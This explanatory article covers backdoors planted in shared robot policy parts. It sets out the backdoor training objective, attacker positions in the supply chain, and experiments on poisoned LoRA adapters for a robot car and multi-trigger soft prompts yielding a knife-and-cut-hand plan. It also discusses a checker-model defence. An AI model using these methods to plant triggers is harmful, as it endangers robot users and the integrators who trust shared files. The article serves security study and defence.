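# Backdoors in shared robot policy modules and LoRA adapters

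## How robot policies are assembled from shared parts, and what a backdoor is

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word or a visible object. A robot policy is the program or model that turns observations and an instruction into robot actions, so a backdoor in one produces movement rather than the text a chatbot would produce.

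Few developers now train a robot policy from scratch. Most download a pretrained model, add a small adapter file that specialises it for their task, perhaps connect it to another company's language model, and run the result on their own robot arm or vehicle. Many of these files come from model hubs, which are public sites such as Hugging Face where people share models, adapters and datasets. Someone who plants a backdoor in one shared file may therefore reach the robots of developers they have no connection to.

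### One instruction, two designs

A robot arm with a camera over the table might be given the instruction "put the cup on the tray". Developers have two main ways to turn that instruction into movement.

One way to build a robot policy is as a pipeline of modules, which are separately supplied parts with defined inputs and outputs. *Robot Collapse* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. A large language model, called the planner, receives the task instruction along with standing instructions about what the robot arm can do. It breaks the task into steps, such as grasping a cup, moving it to a tray and releasing it. The planner sends the steps to the action module and the object names to the perception module. The perception module is a vision-language model, a network trained on images together with text, and it returns the objects' positions. The action module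 uses those positions to run ready-made routines for grasping, moving and placing.

The modules mostly pass each other short text and coordinates, which a person can read. Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026) built one such system for a small wheeled robot in *From Prompt to Physical Action*. Its language model turns the user's sentence into a record in JSON, a common text format for data, with a forward speed, a turning speed and a duration. A control program converts the record into a velocity message and publishes it through ROS 2, a widely used layer of robot software that carries messages between programs. The control program can check whether the record has the right format, but not whether the user asked for the movement it describes.

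The other design is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a single network that maps camera images and an instruction to robot actions. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists three internal components that modern VLA models share: a vision encoder, a language backbone and an action head ("action decoder" in the survey).

*OpenVLA* (2024) introduced an open seven-billion-parameter model of this kind, and *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes how it turns an image into an action. The vision encoder converts the camera image into 256 vectors, one for each patch. A small network called the projector converts these into the format that the language backbone uses for words, and they join the instruction "put the cup on the tray" in one sequence. The backbone then produces seven tokens, which together encode a small change in the position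 and orientation of the robot's hand, along with the state of its gripper. The developers divided the range of motion into 256 bins, and each token stands for one of them. The arm moves, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats about six times a second on a high-end consumer graphics card. The model never writes out where it has located the cup, so developers have nothing comparable to the JSON record to log and inspect.

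The original OpenVLA used the language model's output layer as its action head, but later work often attaches a separate one. The OpenVLA developers' successor recipe uses a four-layer network that outputs continuous values. *SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025) adds an "action expert" that refines random noise into a chunk of future actions. Chunks matter for safety because the robot commonly carries out the entire chunk before the model receives a new observation. At ten actions a second, a 50-action chunk produces five seconds of motion based on a single observation.

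A VLA model is a single network, but it may have as many suppliers as a pipeline does, with the boundaries between their parts hidden inside one file. OpenVLA's developers, for example, built on two vision encoders (SigLIP and DINOv2) and the Llama 2 language model, whose makers released the weights but not the training data.

### LoRA adapters and why people share them

A pretrained model rarely works well on a new robot without further training, and training the whole model takes a lot of computation. *OpenVLA* reports 5 to 15 hours on eight data-centre GPUs for each new task. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which describes experiments on a UR5 industrial arm, gives this as the reason for choosing low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs less computation.

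Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed the method for language models. Most of the work in such a network consists of multiplying vectors by large matrices of weights. LoRA leaves each original matrix W₀ frozen and trains a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is much smaller than d or k. The constant α scales the correction. B starts at zero, so before training the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model, the pretrained model that the adapter modifies. Training changes only A and B, and the LoRA adapter is the file that stores them.

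The saving comes from the shapes of the matrices. The trained numbers for one matrix come to r(d + k), as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out, where full training would adjust d × k. Take a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a typical size:

- Full training: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers.
- LoRA at rank 32: 32 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 262,144 numbers, about 1.6% of the full matrix.

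The share is similar for whole models. Rank-32 adapters on all the linear layers of OpenVLA contain 97.6 million numbers, or 1.4% of the model's 7,188 million, and *SymVD* (2026), a more recent robot-manipulation study, reports 1.45% for the same rank. At two bytes per number, the adapter file is about 200 megabytes, while the base model is more than 14 gigabytes. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues used a rank-4 adapter on some of the matrices and cut the stored file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A lab can therefore keep many adapters with one copy of the base model, and a hobbyist can upload an adapter over a home connection.

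An adapter can change a policy more than the 1.4% figure suggests. In *OpenVLA*'s tests on a table-mounted arm, the rank-32 adapter succeeded in 68.2% of trials and full retraining in 69.7%. With only 33 trials per method, the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the adapter was meaningfully worse. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice for some language tasks, in matrices whose full rank was 12,288. A small adapter may therefore have enough capacity for an unwanted behavior as well as a useful one.

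The scaling factor α/r applies to the whole adapter, so a developer who changes it strengthens or weakens the advertised skill and any hidden behavior together. Hugging Face's *Parameter efficient fine-tuning with PEFT*, the instructions for adapting policies in its robotics library, has an example that sets both α and r to 64. This gives a factor of 1, which applies the adapter's correction at full strength. With α at 8 and r at 32, the factor is a quarter.

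### Soft prompts and merging

A soft prompt is a short set of trained vectors placed before a language model's input to specialise the model without changing its weights. The vectors occupy the positions where words would go but need not correspond to any words, so people cannot read them as they could a written prompt. Twenty vectors of width 4,096 contain 81,920 numbers, less than a third of what LoRA trains for the single matrix above. Hu and colleagues found a close relative, prefix tuning, hard to optimise, and noted that the added vectors in such methods leave less room for the task's input.

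Merging applies to adapters. A developer computes W₀ + (α/r)BA once and saves the result as an ordinary weight matrix, so the model runs no slower than the original. NVIDIA's *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Steps* recommends the step to people who need a standalone model for deployment. The same operation can combine several adapters:

W = W₀ + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

Here s₁ and s₂ are the scaling factors for the two adapters, which might be trained for, say, grasping cups and opening drawers. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) treats such mixing as a separate research area because it could produce a model that handles several tasks without being trained again on all of them. Experiments are needed to determine whether a backdoor in one adapter survives the addition.

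Merging also makes the origin of a behaviour harder to trace. Anyone who has the base model can subtract its weights from the merged model's to recover the total correction, but they generally cannot tell which adapter supplied which part.

### The backdoor objective

Someone who trains a backdoor into a model pursues two aims at once, and Wang and colleagues write the standard objective as a sum of two terms. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker looks for the weights θ that minimise

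E[L(f_θ(x), y)] + λ · E[L(f_θ(τ(x)), y*)]

In the first term, x is an ordinary input, such as a camera image with an instruction, and y is the correct output. The loss L measures how far the model's output f_θ(x) is from the desired one, and E is the average over training examples. The first term alone is ordinary fine-tuning. In the second term, τ(x) is the same input with the trigger added, and y* is the output the attacker wants. The weight λ sets how much the second term matters relative to the first. If the attacker hides the backdoor in a LoRA adapter, θ consists of only A and B, and the base model is unchanged.

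In the cup example, the first term rewards the policy for placing the cup on the tray. The second might reward it for releasing the cup before it reaches the tray whenever a certain sticker is on the table. Because of the first term, the adapter works as described, and a developer who tries it on a few dozen ordinary tasks has no reason to reject it.

The formula assumes a model gives one output per input, which suits an image classifier better than a robot. Moving a cup takes many outputs in a row, and one wrong movement may not affect the result if the policy corrects it after the next image. Wang and colleagues therefore define a successful attack in terms of whole action sequences. The robot must carry out the attacker's sequence in a large share of tasks when the trigger is present, and may depart from the proper sequence in only a very small share when it is absent. The definition gives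 no numbers for "large" or "very small", so each experimenter decides what counts as success.

That test concerns behaviour and doesn't specify how the attacker causes it. Wang and colleagues' own attack inserts an extra module between the planner and perception, without retraining any of the existing models. The module leaves the planner's object names unchanged until a trigger object comes into view, then alters them.

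Backdoors differ from adversarial inputs, which are images, objects or sentences designed to make an unmodified model fail. Jailbreak prompts are one kind of adversarial input. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, distinguish jailbreaks from backdoors by timing. A jailbreak works on the model while it is in use and leaves its parameters unchanged, whereas an attacker plants a backdoor during training or fine-tuning, and it then lies dormant. In principle, an integrator could tell an adversarial input from a backdoor trigger by testing it on a clean copy of the same model. An adversarial input will still tend to cause failures, while a backdoor trigger, such as a sticker on a table, will not. But an integrator who has downloaded the only existing adapter for a task has no clean copy to test. A backdoor also differs from malicious code in a model file, which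 runs when someone loads the file. A backdoor in an adapter consists only of weight values, so a scanner that looks for code will not detect it.

### Counting successes

Experimenters report clean performance, which is the success rate on ordinary inputs without a trigger, and attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of triggered trials in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs. The table gives invented results for a clean adapter and a backdoored one on the cup task, where the attacker intends the robot to drop the cup short of the tray.

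| Adapter | Trigger in view | Trials | Cup on tray | Cup dropped short of tray | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | no | 50 | 45 | 0 | 5 |
| Clean | yes | 50 | 45 | 1 | 4 |
| Backdoored | no | 50 | 44 | 0 | 6 |
| Backdoored | yes | 50 | 6 | 41 | 3 |

The backdoored adapter has a clean performance of 44/50 (88%) and an ASR of 41/50 (82%). The clean adapter has a clean performance of 90% and an ASR of 2%. Clean performance doesn't distinguish the two adapters, because a difference of one trial in fifty is well within chance.

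The clean adapter's triggered trials provide a baseline, because robots often fail without being attacked. OpenVLA, for example, typically succeeded in fewer than 90% of trials on the tasks its developers tested. If an experimenter counted every failed task under the trigger as a success for the attacker, the backdoored adapter's ASR would rise to 88%, but the clean adapter would also score 10%. A reported ASR therefore means little unless the reader knows which behaviour counted as a success and how often a clean policy does the same thing. Small samples add further uncertainty. With 50 trials, an observed ASR of 82% is compatible with a true rate from about 69% to 90%.

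### Who supplies what

CoRL2026-CSI's *IsaacLab-smolVLA-SO101-Multitask-8epoch*, a LoRA adapter on Hugging Face for the low-cost SO-101 robot arm, is an example of how many parties can contribute to one policy. There is no reason to think anything is wrong with this adapter.

The base-model publisher is LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics project, which released the SmolVLA model that the adapter modifies. Large companies also publish base models. In July 2026, NVIDIA and Hugging Face announced that they were bringing NVIDIA's GR00T 1.7 model to the LeRobot library, according to The Robot Report's *NVIDIA and Hugging Face bring new models and frameworks to LeRobot* (2026).

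Data suppliers contribute at two levels, the adapter and the base model. CoRL2026-CSI trained its adapter on 3,300 simulated episodes covering 11 tasks, from a dataset under its own name. Shukor and colleagues pretrained the base model, SmolVLA, on 481 datasets uploaded by members of the public, with 22,900 episodes in all. They selected these datasets by robot type, number of episodes, general quality and frame coverage. A carefully poisoned dataset could meet all of these criteria. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September 2025 over 2,200 contributors had shared more than 16,000 datasets in the library's format. The number of robotics datasets on Hugging Face's hub rose from 1,145 in 2024 to 26,991 in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026).

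The adapter here was uploaded by CoRL2026-CSI. Of the 267 weight arrays in its file, only 112 are LoRA matrices. The other 155 are fully retrained layers, including the whole action expert, so the part of the network that produces the movements comes entirely from the uploader. Uploading a model takes little effort. Arm's tutorial *Fine-tune SmolVLA for an SO-101 pick-and-place task on an NVIDIA DGX Spark* includes a setting that stops the software from automatically sending the trained model to the hub.

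The hub stores the files and shows which base model and dataset the uploader named. The integrator, the developer who assembles parts from several suppliers into a working robot, picks the adapter by typing its name into a command. The user gives the instruction and puts the cup on the table, and may set off a trigger without knowing it exists.

Any of these people could be the attacker, and studies differ on which one they choose. In Xie and Wei-Kocsis, the attacker uploads the adapter and the integrator is the victim. The attacker controls neither the robot's software nor what anyone later says to it, so the backdoor fires only if somebody else happens to use the trigger phrase. In Wang and colleagues, the attacker is the integrator, an outside firm that the robot's owner has hired to connect trusted models. This attacker needs no access to any model's weights or training data, but must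 get an object in front of the camera. Screening downloaded adapters might catch a malicious uploader but would not stop a malicious integrator.

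## Analyses and surveys: does modularity enlarge the attack surface?

An attack surface is the set of places where an attacker can access a system. The 2026 surveys of robot security assess its size by identifying who supplies each component and by classifying published attacks. They don't count incidents, so the case for and against modularity rests mainly on argument.

### Why more parts could mean more risk

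Each part comes from someone the integrator has to trust. A robot that puts cups on trays might combine a planner, a perception model, a base policy, an adapter, a training dataset and message-passing software from six different suppliers. If each part independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9%.

The 1% is invented, so the 5.9% is not an estimate for real robots. The independence assumption most obviously fails, since several parts may come from one publisher. If breaking into one publisher's account let an attacker replace all six parts at once, the chance for the whole system would be close to 1%. Dependence between the parts cannot raise it above 6%, the sum of the six chances. The result depends more on the assumption that a backdoor in any part is a backdoor in the robot. If only half of all backdoors still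 worked after assembly, the 5.9% would fall to 3.0%, and if only a tenth did, it would fall to 0.6%.

The integrator also sees little of how each supplier trained its part. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on robots that use large pretrained models, points out that defences often assume access to a model's weights, while real systems increasingly rely on third-party components and closed interfaces. Robots often lack unified records of where their models came from and when they were updated. Seven of the eight attacks that the review files under "model compromise" need full access to the model. The review counts this as a practical restriction, but it does not restrict an attacker who trains an adapter and uploads it.

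Integrators combine parts that suppliers have tested only in isolation. According to Gong and colleagues, components that are trustworthy individually can create new risks in combination, and these risks are hard to detect or to trace to one part. Ma and colleagues argue more broadly that safety is "not compositional" because actions that are safe one at a time can add up to an unsafe movement. Both points are about robots in general, and neither survey demonstrates its point with backdoored adapters.

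The number of combinations to test also grows quickly. A lab with 20 adapters can merge them into 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. At 50 trials each, testing the adapters individually takes 1,000 trials, and testing every pair and triple takes another 66,500, or about 46 days of continuous running at one minute per trial. If the lab tries three scaling factors for each adapter, the 1,140 triples become 30,780 different policies.

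This calculation assumes that any combination might behave in a way its members do not on their own. It describes how much testing someone would need to do to certify a whole collection. An integrator who ships one robot with three particular adapters at fixed scaling factors has only one combination to test, though ordinary trials would still miss a dormant backdoor.

Finally, a flaw in one shared component can affect many robots. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety in Embodied AI* that many systems use the same few vision encoders, so a weakness in one encoder carries over to everything built on it. One of their examples is SigLIP, which is one of OpenVLA's two encoders.

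Sharing an adapter makes robots more likely to fail together. If 1,000 robots each use an independently made adapter, and each adapter has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, about ten robots will have one. If all 1,000 use the same adapter, there is a 1% chance that all of them have a backdoor and a 99% chance that none do. The average is ten in both cases, but only sharing makes it at all likely that the whole fleet is compromised. A popular adapter is therefore a more attractive target, but it is also more worth inspecting, because one careful check protects every robot that uses it.

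### Why modularity could also help

Comparing the 5.9% figure with a 1% risk for a one-part robot is unfair, because a single VLA model such as OpenVLA also has several suppliers, and the same arithmetic applies to them. Someone who buys from one supplier deals directly with fewer people but may still have to trust just as many.

Combining a robot's functions in one network may even add weaknesses. *AttackVLA* (2025), which compares attacks on VLA models, argues that the tight integration of vision, language and action itself expands the attack surface. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, observe that training can embed malicious behaviour directly in such a model's movements, without the model producing a plan that a person could check. A separate planner produces a plan that the integrator can examine before the robot moves. Ma and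 colleagues similarly describe older robots, with separate modules for perception, decisions and movement, as predictable enough for engineers to validate systematically.

The boundary between two modules can also stop an attack. If a planner can send only a forward speed, a turning speed and a duration, nothing else it produces reaches the motors. Some backdoors fail at this boundary. In Xie and Wei-Kocsis's experiments, backdoors planted in a planner's free-text reasoning were less reliable than those planted in its structured commands. But a valid command can still be wrong, such as "drive forward" when the user has said "stop".

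An integrator can add a checker from another supplier to compare each command with the user's instruction. If we generously assume that an uncompromised checker catches every wrong command, a backdoor in the planner gets through only when the checker is compromised too. When each has an independent 1% risk of being compromised, both are compromised in one in 10,000 cases. But if they are built on the same base model, one backdoor could compromise both, and the risk could be as high as one in 100. Liu and colleagues warn that a language model judging another's plans may share its weaknesses if the two use the same model, similar prompts or the same information about the scene.

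Modules are also easier to test and replace. An integrator can run a perception module on a thousand photographs and compare the positions it returns with the true ones, without moving the arm. If a planner behaves oddly, the integrator can swap in another and repeat the tasks, which helps locate the fault. Fixing the same fault in a single VLA model may require retraining it.

An adapter has similar advantages until it is merged into the base model. Removing it restores the base model exactly, and an automated scanner has far fewer weights to analyse than in the whole model. The smaller size doesn't help a person inspecting the file, because even millions of weights are too many to interpret by reading.

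The opposing case is strong, but it mostly describes precautions an integrator could take. Modularity probably enlarges the attack surface for someone who downloads several parts, merges the adapters and tests the result on a few dozen ordinary tasks, because they take on extra suppliers and get almost none of the protection. It may not do so if the integrator keeps the parts separate, checks what passes between them and uses checkers that don't share a base model with the planner.

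### What each attacker can touch

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers by their access. An attacker might alter training data, edit a model's weights, release an adapter on a sharing platform, or upload data to a fine-tuning service without seeing the model. The table below applies these distinctions to robots and adds another kind of attacker, the supplier of a whole module.

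| Attacker position | Can touch | Usually cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| Part supplier, such as the maker of a planner or perception model | The module's weights and code, and everything it sends to other modules | How the next module interprets that output, and which commands the controller rejects |
| Adapter uploader | The adapter's matrices, any retrained layers in the same file, and its description on the hub | Which other adapters the integrator will merge with it, at what scaling factors, and how users will word their instructions |
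| Data supplier | The images, instructions and recorded movements in its dataset | Whether a developer will select the dataset, what share of the training data it will form, and the training settings |
| Base-model publisher | All of the base model's weights before release | Which tasks, data and adapters others will add, and whether their fine-tuning will weaken the backdoor |

The last column consists mostly of choices that other people make later. Modularity therefore also hinders these attackers, because they must plant something that works in a robot they have never seen. The malicious integrator in Wang and colleagues' attack doesn't have this problem because that attacker chooses and connects the parts.

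One party can hold several positions, for example when an uploader trains an adapter on its own dataset. A data supplier does not need access to any weights to plant a backdoor. In their survey of VLA safety, Li and colleagues describe a customer who submits a poisoned dataset to a LoRA fine-tuning service, which then trains the backdoor into the adapted model.

### How the surveys classify the attacks

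A downloaded adapter could make a robot drop a cup whenever a certain sticker is on the table. The surveys would put such an adapter in different categories.

Li and colleagues' VLA survey sorts attacks by timing, so it would class the adapter's backdoor as a training-time attack. Li, Zheng and colleagues sort attacks by the ability they target, and discuss backdoors separately under perception, planning and action. The same adapter could appear under perception if it made the robot misjudge where the tray is, or under action if it opened the gripper early.

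Gong and colleagues classify risks by where they enter. Their "foundation model layer" includes adapters, along with weights and checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model), but they place Xie and Wei-Kocsis's poisoned adapter in the "supporting ecosystem layer" because it arrives through a distribution channel that robots trust. A reader who looked only at the model layer would miss the study closest to this example. *Physical AI* (2026), a broader survey, separates backdoors that enter during training from attacks during operation, and puts tampering with model updates in the second group. A malicious adapter that arrives as an update could fit both categories.

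Only Ma and colleagues treat backdoors in modular pipelines as a separate category, in which the attacker violates the trust boundary between modules. They group this category with poisoned prompt examples and rate the risk as medium. They rate poisoned training and physical triggers as high risk.

Liu and colleagues draw the most useful distinction, between where an attacker plants a backdoor and what carries its trigger. In the sticker example, the attacker plants the backdoor in the adapter before the robot is deployed, and the camera image carries the trigger. Liu and colleagues therefore classify such an attack under "model, data and supply chain" and record the camera separately. An uploader could use the same route to plant a backdoor that responds to a spoken word or the arm's position.

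As a defence, filtering camera images might block the sticker, but it would leave the backdoor in place and would not stop a spoken trigger. Checking the adapter before installing it could, in principle, protect against both triggers.

### How many of the attacks target a shared part

"Supply chain" is a loose label in this literature, and it often refers to training data. Liu and colleagues list 58 attacks published up to August 2026 and assign 16 of them to the model, data and supply-chain category. The 16 divide as follows by what the attacker alters:

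- Two attack a part of a robot pipeline. They are Wang and colleagues' inserted module, which the surveys call TrojanRobot, and Xie and Wei-Kocsis's LoRA adapter.
- Four give the attacker control of the fine-tuning process or the released model, going by Gong and colleagues' descriptions. Their names are BadVLA, INFUSE, BALD and BEAT.
- Six poison the demonstrations from which a robot policy learns. These are GoBA, State Backdoor, SilentDrift, DropVLA, Clean-Action and the backdoor in *AttackVLA*.
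- One poisons the worked examples in a language model's prompt and leaves the model itself unchanged.
- One, FlowHijack, interferes with how a VLA model generates movements, a description that fits either poisoned data or control of the training.
- Two plant no backdoor in a model. One is a robot software package that steals security credentials, and the other is a privacy attack that infers which data a developer used for training.

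On a strict reading, two of the 16 use a backdoor to attack a separately supplied part of a robot's software. Including the cases where the attacker could hand over a finished model brings the total to six. BadVLA is borderline because Li and colleagues' VLA survey discusses it alongside poisoned demonstrations, while *ATAAT* (2026), a paper on planting backdoors in VLA models, places it in a setting where an outside service does the training.

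All seven training-time attacks in the VLA survey's summary table appear among the 16, and so do all 11 that Gong and colleagues file under model or supply-chain compromise. This overlap is expected, since Liu and colleagues used both surveys as starting points for their search. Ma and colleagues discuss one backdoor attack missing from the 58, TabVLA, which also works through poisoned fine-tuning data. The newer *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) also attributes training-time backdoors to poisoned demonstrations.

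None of these counts shows how often compromise occurs. Sixteen of 58 is 27.6%, but Liu and colleagues caution that the number of papers on a type of attack measures researchers' attention, and that VLA attacks are popular partly because they are relatively easy to measure. Replacing the invented 1% with a realistic figure would require examining the files that developers download.

The surveys are no better a guide to whether a backdoor survives assembly. Gong and colleagues rate all eight of their model-compromise attacks as highly effective, but each rating reflects the original experimenters' test conditions, and results can change a great deal under others. When Li, Liu and colleagues reran published attacks on language models, attacks that edit weights had less effect on newer open models than on older ones. Backdoors that carried over from one language to another almost perfectly in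 larger models failed entirely in models of one to four billion parameters.

Ma and colleagues state that pipeline backdoors survive the reuse of modules, citing TrojanRobot. But in TrojanRobot the attacker adds the malicious module while connecting the parts, so the backdoor doesn't have to survive any later assembly. A backdoor in an uploaded adapter has to keep working after someone else has rescaled the adapter, merged it with others and connected it to a different robot, and only experiments can show how often it does.

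## Experiments with poisoned adapters and soft prompts in language-model planners

A language-model planner writes text, and other software turns that text into motion. A backdoor in the planner therefore matters only if that software acts on the altered text.

Two teams have traced the effects of such a backdoor through to a robot's movements. Xie and Wei-Kocsis, of Purdue University, poisoned LoRA adapters for a small robot car. Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Troj*, poisoned soft prompts for a household robot and left the language model unchanged. Experiments like these can show that an attack works under conditions the experimenters chose, but not how often anyone attempts it or how common those conditions are in robots that people use.

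### From a sentence to the wheels

In the robot car, an interaction program passes the user's sentence to the language model on a local computer. The model's standing instructions contain a short library of movements. The entry for moving forward sets a forward speed of 1, a turning speed of 0 and a duration of 1 second. If the user asks the car to move forward, the model should return those three values as a JSON record, which the control program turns into a velocity message for the wheels. If the speed is in metres per second, as is usual in ROS, the car moves forward one metre.

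The attacker trains an adapter, uploads it and has no further contact with the robot. The planted behaviour was a left turn on the spot, whatever the user had asked for, and the trigger was an ordinary two-word name for the robot.

Xie and Wei-Kocsis tried two ways of training this behaviour into the adapter:

- **Reasoning-level poisoning:** the adapter learns to name a movement in plain words, and the trigger makes it name the wrong one. The ROS 2 software then prompts the model again to produce the JSON record.
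- **Structured-output poisoning:** the adapter learns to write the JSON record directly from the user's sentence, and the trigger makes it write the wrong speeds.

Each training set had about 500 clean samples and 300 poisoned ones, or 37.5% poisoned. That is a large share, although Xie and Wei-Kocsis describe it as consistent with earlier findings that a small share of poisoned data is enough. Someone who contributes data to another developer's training set would rarely control that much of it, but someone who trains and uploads an adapter controls the whole set. For that attacker, a high share has no drawback as long as the adapter still works on ordinary commands.

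The researchers trained adapters for four models with seven to nine billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama. They tested the adapters in Turtlesim, a simple ROS simulator, and on a physical car.

### What reached the wheels

Reasoning-level poisoning did not reliably change the car's movement. The trigger made the model name a left turn, as intended, but when the software then prompted the model for the JSON record, the model reverted to the user's original request and the car moved correctly. The paper gives no success rate for this version.

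The likely explanation is that the model still had the user's sentence in its context when it wrote the record, and its training had linked the trigger to wrong words but never to wrong numbers. If so, the result depends on this particular pipeline. If ordinary code had instead looked up the phrase "turn left" in a table and sent the matching speeds to the wheels, the wrong words would have produced the wrong movement. The experiment shows that a backdoor has to alter the output that the next program acts on, but it doesn't show that backdoors in a planner's reasoning are harmless.

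With structured-output poisoning, the attack success rate averaged about 83% across the four models, with clean performance above 93%. The car responded in under a second, as it had before the attack, so the attack could not be detected from its response time. Xie and Wei-Kocsis describe the results for individual models as consistently high but show them only in a bar chart. They don't say how many commands they tested, so the margin of error can't be calculated, and they don't separate the car's results from the simulator's.

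They counted an attack as successful only if the user asked for something other than a left turn, the sentence contained the trigger, and the robot turned left. A car that stalled or drove in another wrong direction did not count.

The evidence that the backdoor is hard to notice is weaker. The system got nearly 100% of clean commands right before poisoning. A clean performance of just over 93% after poisoning would mean three or four errors in 50 commands, which is a lot for a car with four basic movements. Xie and Wei-Kocsis report no results for an adapter trained only on the 500 clean samples, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the backdoor rather than from fine-tuning. An integrator who saw those errors might reject the adapter as mediocre without suspecting an attack.

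The attacker also has to know which fields the control program expects. Existing software such as ROS-LLM and ROSGPT makes this easier by standardising how language models send commands to ROS. An adapter advertised for one of these packages has to produce the right format to be useful. If an integrator converted the adapter's records into another format, the malicious speeds would still carry over with the legitimate ones.

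The study covers one trigger, one malicious action and one adapter at a time, with each adapter on the base model it was trained for. It shows that a backdoor in the planner can affect what the robot's motors do, but it does not test whether the backdoor still works after merging or a change in the adapter's scaling factor.

### A second model as a checker

Xie and Wei-Kocsis then added a second language model, Llama-3-8B, between the planner and the control program. It checks whether the proposed JSON record matches the user's sentence. If it finds a mismatch, the software blocks the command and issues a warning. In preliminary trials, models of around three billion parameters gave inconsistent judgments and badly formed JSON.

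The checker cut the attack success rate from 83% to about 20%. Clean performance stayed about the same, which suggests the checker rarely blocked legitimate commands.

This test was fairly easy because a left turn plainly contradicts "move forward", yet the checker still missed about a quarter of such cases. A backdoor that made the car drive forward for three seconds instead of one might be harder to catch, because the user's instruction doesn't specify a duration.

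The checker also increased the time between the user's input and the car's movement from under one second to 8–9 seconds. (These figures leave out the DeepSeek model, whose response times varied widely after fine-tuning.) At 0.5 metres per second, a robot travels:

- 0.5 × 8 = 4 metres in 8 seconds
- 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 metres in 9 seconds

If a robot is three metres from a staircase when its user says "stop", a command that takes eight seconds to get through the checker arrives too late. Without the checker, the robot would travel less than half a metre before responding.

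That calculation assumes that the robot keeps moving until it receives a new command. The sample commands in the Purdue study last one second, and a robot that halts after each one would wait safely while the checker worked. But it would average only about 5 centimetres per second, because it would wait 8 or 9 seconds after each half metre of travel.

An integrator could let stop commands bypass the checker. This would deal with the staircase, but a backdoor could then halt the robot at a dangerous moment. *Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2026) used an emergency stop as the malicious action in its attack on simulated four-legged robots.

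The checker adds seven or eight seconds, and part of that delay may come from how it was built. It is about the same size as the planner, which answers in under a second, so size alone doesn't explain the delay. Xie and Wei-Kocsis attribute it to running two models and comparing meanings. If the checker writes a long analysis before each verdict, for example, limiting it to "yes" or "no" might make it much faster, though possibly less accurate.

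### A backdoor in a soft prompt

Al Nahian and colleagues presented MuTRAP, an attack they first called Robo-Troj, at the robotics conference IROS 2026. It targets systems in which one language model on a central server plans for many robots. The model's weights stay frozen, and each robot has its own soft prompt that adapts the model to its work, so a kitchen robot and a hospital robot can get suitable plans from the same server. The user can ask for coffee without describing the kitchen, and the model returns a list of steps.

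The attacker either supplies poisoned data for training the soft prompt or has access to the training itself. After deployment, the attacker can't alter the model or the soft prompt but can add words to the requests the robot receives.

The soft prompt in these experiments consists of 64 vectors. For Llama-2-7B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the prompt has 262,144 numbers and takes up about half a megabyte at two bytes per number. This file has to hold all of the robot's specialisation as well as the backdoor.

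In slightly simplified notation, the attacker looks for the soft prompt P that minimises

E[L(F(P ⊕ x), y)] + E[L(F(P ⊕ x ⊕ tᵢ), y*)]

Here F is the frozen language model, x is the user's request, tᵢ is one of several triggers, and ⊕ denotes concatenation. As in the standard backdoor objective, y is the correct plan and y* is the attacker's. The two terms have equal weight, training changes only P, and any of the triggers can make the model produce y*.

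Most earlier attacks on language models used a single trigger word that the attacker picked by hand. Al Nahian and colleagues wanted several triggers, so that the attack would still work if a defender discovered one, and so that different triggers could cause different kinds of harm. They used training to estimate which word fragments worked best as triggers. They then drew as many two-fragment triggers as they needed from the resulting probabilities and trained the soft prompt on the whole set.

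### How well the triggers worked

The training data came from VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities. In the main experiments, the attacker's plan had three steps: find a knife, pick it up and cut a hand. The table shows the results for the optimised triggers.

| Triggers | Model | ASR | Clean requests without harmful steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | GPT2-Large | 100% for both | 99.9% |
| 2 | GPT-J-6B | 99.6% and 99.9% | 100% |
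| 2 | Llama-2-7B | 99.9% for both | 100% |
| 5 | not stated | 98.6% to 99.3% | 99.8% |
| 10 | GPT2-Large | 97.5% for the weakest | 99.2% |
| 20 | GPT2-Large | 98.1% for the weakest | 99.6% |

Adding triggers weakened the attack very little. This wasn't a controlled comparison, however, because the experiments with 10 and 20 triggers also used a smaller share of poisoned data. In another test, two triggers produced two different malicious plans, each with an attack success rate of 99.1%.

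ASR is defined unusually here, as the share of the attacker's steps that appear in the plan, averaged over all triggered requests. A plan in which the robot finds a knife and picks it up, but never cuts anything, scores two-thirds. This partial credit hardly matters at 99.9%, since nearly every plan must contain all three steps, but it makes the figures hard to compare with the 83% from the robot car. The three models in the first rows are also old, and a later version of the work added four newer ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

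Optimising the triggers had its largest effect on accidental activation. Al Nahian and colleagues added non-trigger words to the requests and counted how often the malicious plan appeared anyway. It appeared in 71.6% of cases with 10 hand-picked or random triggers, but in only 2.5% with 10 optimised triggers. With the hand-picked or random triggers, the model had apparently learned to treat almost any odd word in that position as a trigger.

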